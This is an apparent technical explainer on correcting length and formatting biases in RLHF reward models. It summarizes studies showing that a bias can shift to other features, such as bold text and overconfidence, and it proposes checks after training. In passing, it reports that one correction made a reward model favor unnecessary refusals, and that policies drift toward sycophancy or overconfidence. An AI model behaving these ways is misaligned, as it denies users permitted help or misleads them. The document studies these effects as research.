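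Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that this loss was not meaningful, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and a direction found on one kind of data may not work on another. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new direction instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

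Some biases can't be removed this way. When the researchers tried to reduce reward models' tendency to favor answers that agree with the user, they also weakened the models' preference for agreeing with users who were right. Formatting might pose a similar problem if the model represents "has a list" and "is well organized" in nearly the same way. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting-related features inside a reward model, raised scores on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 10.3 points but lowered them on the easy pairs by 5.5, according to figures quoted by Wang and colleagues.

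### What recorded display settings add

All of these methods work on the text of the answers. If a team has also recorded how each pair looked on the screen, it can estimate part of the display's effect separately:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(score A − score B + λ × left + γ × d × rendered)

The term λ × left is the effect of position, as in the regression for experiments. The variable d is 1 if only A has a list, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The variable rendered is 1 if the screen displayed Markdown as formatting and 0 if it showed the raw marks. Training estimates λ and γ together with the scores. A setting that is the same for both answers, such as the renderer, cancels out of a simple difference, so the formula multiplies it by d, the difference in formatting.

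Suppose half of the raters saw rendered lists and the other half saw raw markup. When two answers were otherwise equal, the one with a list won 60% of the time if rendered and 50% if not. If the training data records which version each rater saw, the reward model can learn that a list adds 0.41 to the reward when rendered and nothing otherwise. The team can then include the 0.41 for a chat window and leave it out for a voice assistant. Without that record, lists win 55% of the time in the combined data, and the model learns to add 0.20 for a list, which is wrong for both products.

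After training, the team drops the λ term because users see one answer at a time. If the position of each answer was random but unrecorded, it would act mostly as noise. Unrecorded faults that affect particular kinds of answer, such as the broken egg table, are worse because training can then link those answers' lost comparisons only to features of their text.

None of the correction studies described here used display settings, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Recording a setting doesn't help if it never varies or always coincides with something else. If one company's raters all saw rendered Markdown and another's all saw raw text, the regression can't separate the effect of the display from a difference between the raters. To avoid this, a team can randomly assign a small share of each company's raters to the other display.

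## Checking that a correction removed the bias

After correcting a reward model for length or formatting, a team can test whether it still favors the longer or more heavily formatted answer in pairs of existing answers. Even if the model passes this test, a policy trained with it can be worse than one trained without the correction, because during training the reward model scores answers that were not in the test.

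### Old answers and new ones

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) distinguishes tests on a fixed set of answers from tests on answers the model writes itself. The results can differ when the model's own answers are unlike those in the set, which often happens during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning raised the average length of one model's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A test built from the shorter answers would show little about how a reward model scores the longer ones.

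*R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy in the same way with each of two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The rewards rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other got much worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), training with an AI judge that had 79.2% accuracy on existing answers produced a better policy than training with a later, more accurate version of it.

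One reason for such results is that ranking accuracy counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm in training and a few even help. Its alternative measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly concludes that high benchmark accuracy is necessary for a reward model but not sufficient. It describes its scores as a good guide for best-of-n selection but a less reliable one for PPO, where the result also depends on the training setup.

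### What happens when one feature is removed

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study corrections that target a single feature, such as length. Their standard correction is

corrected score = score − g × feature

where g is the feature's coefficient in a regression of the score on all the measured features, fitted on the test answers. On those answers, the corrected score no longer depends on the targeted feature in this regression, and its dependence on the others is unchanged.

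Suppose a reward model's score is correctness + 0.6 × length + 0.5 × bold share, where bold share is the proportion of the text in bold. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The correction subtracts 0.6 × length.

Training then raises the score, while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to where it started. If the features are normally distributed, the average of each one moves by

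(sum over all features of weight × correlation with this feature) ÷ β

Let β be 1. Suppose that in the starting policy's answers, length correlates with bold share at −0.5, because one bold phrase takes up more of a short answer. Suppose also that length correlates with correctness at 0.2 and that bold share is uncorrelated with correctness.

| Average change during training | Original score | Corrected score |
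|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6 − 0.25 + 0.2 = +0.55 | −0.25 + 0.2 = −0.05 |
| Bold share | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.20 | +0.50 |
| Correctness | 1 + 0.12 = +1.12 | +1.00 |

After the correction, answers stop getting longer, but bold share rises more than twice as much as it did before, and correctness improves less. The reward for length had limited bold share, because longer answers have a lower bold share. The reward model's weight on bold share is still 0.5, so testing that weight on old answers would show no change. But bold share now accounts for 0.25 of the policy's 1.25-point gain in score (20%), up from 0.10 of 1.55 points (6%) before the correction.

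### Five outcomes that look the same on old answers

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained with it to the policy trained without it. They ask whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any other irrelevant feature changed. In the example, correctness is the only thing that matters for quality, and different starting policies produce all of the main outcomes:

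| Length's correlation with bold share | Length's correlation with correctness | Effect on bold share | Effect on correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.12 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.30 | +0.12 | Better answers, but more of another bias |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.30 | −0.12 | Bias moved elsewhere |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.12 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The labels need some care. In the last row, the correction still makes answers shorter, which users may welcome. The definitions also count any change in another irrelevant feature as moved bias if quality does not improve, even a fall in bold share.

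The table also shows the idea behind the paper's proof. All five rows have the same reward model, correction and old test answers, and differ only in the starting policy. Any score computed from the old answers is therefore the same in every row, so it can't be used to predict which outcome will occur. This is true even if the testers know exactly how good each old answer is, or test for ten features instead of one.

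The proof requires the test answers to come from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in most public benchmarks. If they come from the starting policy, a team can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produced.

Benchmarks are still useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. Accuracy therefore helps in choosing between reward models, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a particular correction worked.

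A second proof shows that measuring quality and the other features on both trained policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the hard part is measuring true quality and knowing which features to measure.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test whether bias shifts in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from the reward model's score, and trained with four random seeds at each λ of 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the model also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be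 correct. The table shows averages, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
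| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 with no penalty to 0.65 with the larger penalty.

A team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the larger penalty a success. Training without a penalty left free-form accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers describe the result as bias moving from length to confidence. They attribute the shift to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models, which tend to score confident answers higher.

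The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in calibration error comes from wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favored confidence in the new policy's answers or count refusals, so overcorrection could account for part of the loss. The wide interval for accuracy at the largest penalty suggests that the four runs differed considerably. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

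### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each used to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction, a calibration method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so by this measure it appears successful.

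But a reward model selects among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on general requests and from 0.076 to 0.096 on school mathematics. The selected answers to general requests got worse for two of the five reward models, better for two and stayed about the same for one. One reward model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

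The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from inside the reward model. It improved the selected answers to general requests for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth. The comparison may favor this method, because three of the paper's authors helped develop it and the calibration ran at a default setting. Most of the changes were also small. The more useful result is that both methods helped some reward models and harmed others.

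The paper then surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reports the evidence needed to certify success:

- Five show quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve report better quality on the policy's own answers, but do not adequately track other features.
- Thirteen do not report a change in the policy's quality that readers can attribute to the correction.

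Many of these corrections may have worked despite the missing evidence. The survey does include a clear example of a style correction with a side effect, the reweighting method by Wang, Donoway and Murfet. Accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points because the method reduced the weight of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. This apparently made the reward model favor unnecessary refusals.

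### Checks after training

These checks combine the paper's recommendations with some additions for formatting:

1. **Train a comparison policy.** Train one policy with the original reward model and one with the corrected one, from the same starting policy and with several random seeds. Best-of-n selection is a cheaper first check.
2. **Measure several features on new answers.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For a formatting correction, also count bold phrases, headings, list items, tables, emoji and refusals, both per answer and per 100 words where that makes sense.
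3. **Compare answers to the same prompt.** A correlation across all prompts can disappear while the correlation within prompts grows.
4. **Measure correctness separately.** Use open-ended questions with known answers, or have experts check the facts. Ordinary raters miss more errors in assertive answers, so their preferences can't do this job.
5. **Use more than one starting policy.** At least one should come from a different model family, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.
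6. **Record the spread of the scores.** If a correction halves every score, rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if the penalty for leaving the starting policy had doubled.
7. **If quality falls, try weaker corrections.** If removing half of the feature's effect works better than removing none, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

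Someone should also read a sample of the answers, since bias can move to a feature nobody listed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 94% of one highly rated policy's answers began with the same line, which a count of bold phrases would not have caught.

A team can use existing answers to choose what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 AI responses to people whom other internet users had judged in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not clearly change in the training experiment.

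A longer list of features also produces more false alarms. If a team tests ten independent features that did not change, each at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent change. The team should therefore confirm a surprising result with new training runs. Even if the tests find no changes, the bias could still have shifted to a feature that is not on the list.

### Showing the new answers to fresh raters

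One way to learn how people respond to the new policy's formatting is to have fresh raters judge its answers under both rich and plain rendering. Measurements of the text can't show this. The proposal is inferred from the evidence on rendering and on bias that moves, and none of these studies tested it.

Raters would compare two answers to each new prompt, one from the policy trained with the corrected reward model and one from the policy trained without the correction. A random half of the raters would see both answers with the Markdown rendered, and the other half would see both with the Markdown symbols removed. The prompts should not require tables or code, which plain text would damage. Other people would check whether the answers are correct.

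Suppose the corrected policy wins 45% of comparisons in the rich view and 52% in the plain view. The words are the same in both views, so apart from chance, only the display can explain the seven-point gap. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 800 independent comparisons in each view.

| Correctness of corrected policy | Rich view | Plain view | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Any result | Any result | The correction failed, through overcorrection or a shift to another bias |
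| Same or higher | Wins or ties | Wins or ties | The correction worked, if the other measured features are stable |
| Same or higher | Loses | Wins or ties | Raters like the uncorrected policy's visible formatting |
| Same or higher | Wins or ties | Loses | Raters like the corrected policy's visible formatting, so bias may have moved to another visual feature |
| Same or higher | Loses | Loses | The corrected policy's answers lack something raters value in the text, such as detail or a confident tone |

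Correctness comes first because raters may prefer a confidently wrong policy in both views. A tie in both views could also mean that the correction had no effect, and the feature counts would help determine whether it did.

The third row is the hardest to interpret because the correction may have removed either useful structure or decoration. The team can distinguish the two by testing how well readers catch errors and understand the answers. If the uncorrected policy's formatting helps readers, the team should weaken the correction. If it clearly does not, the team can keep the correction, since the lost votes are an expected result of removing the bias.
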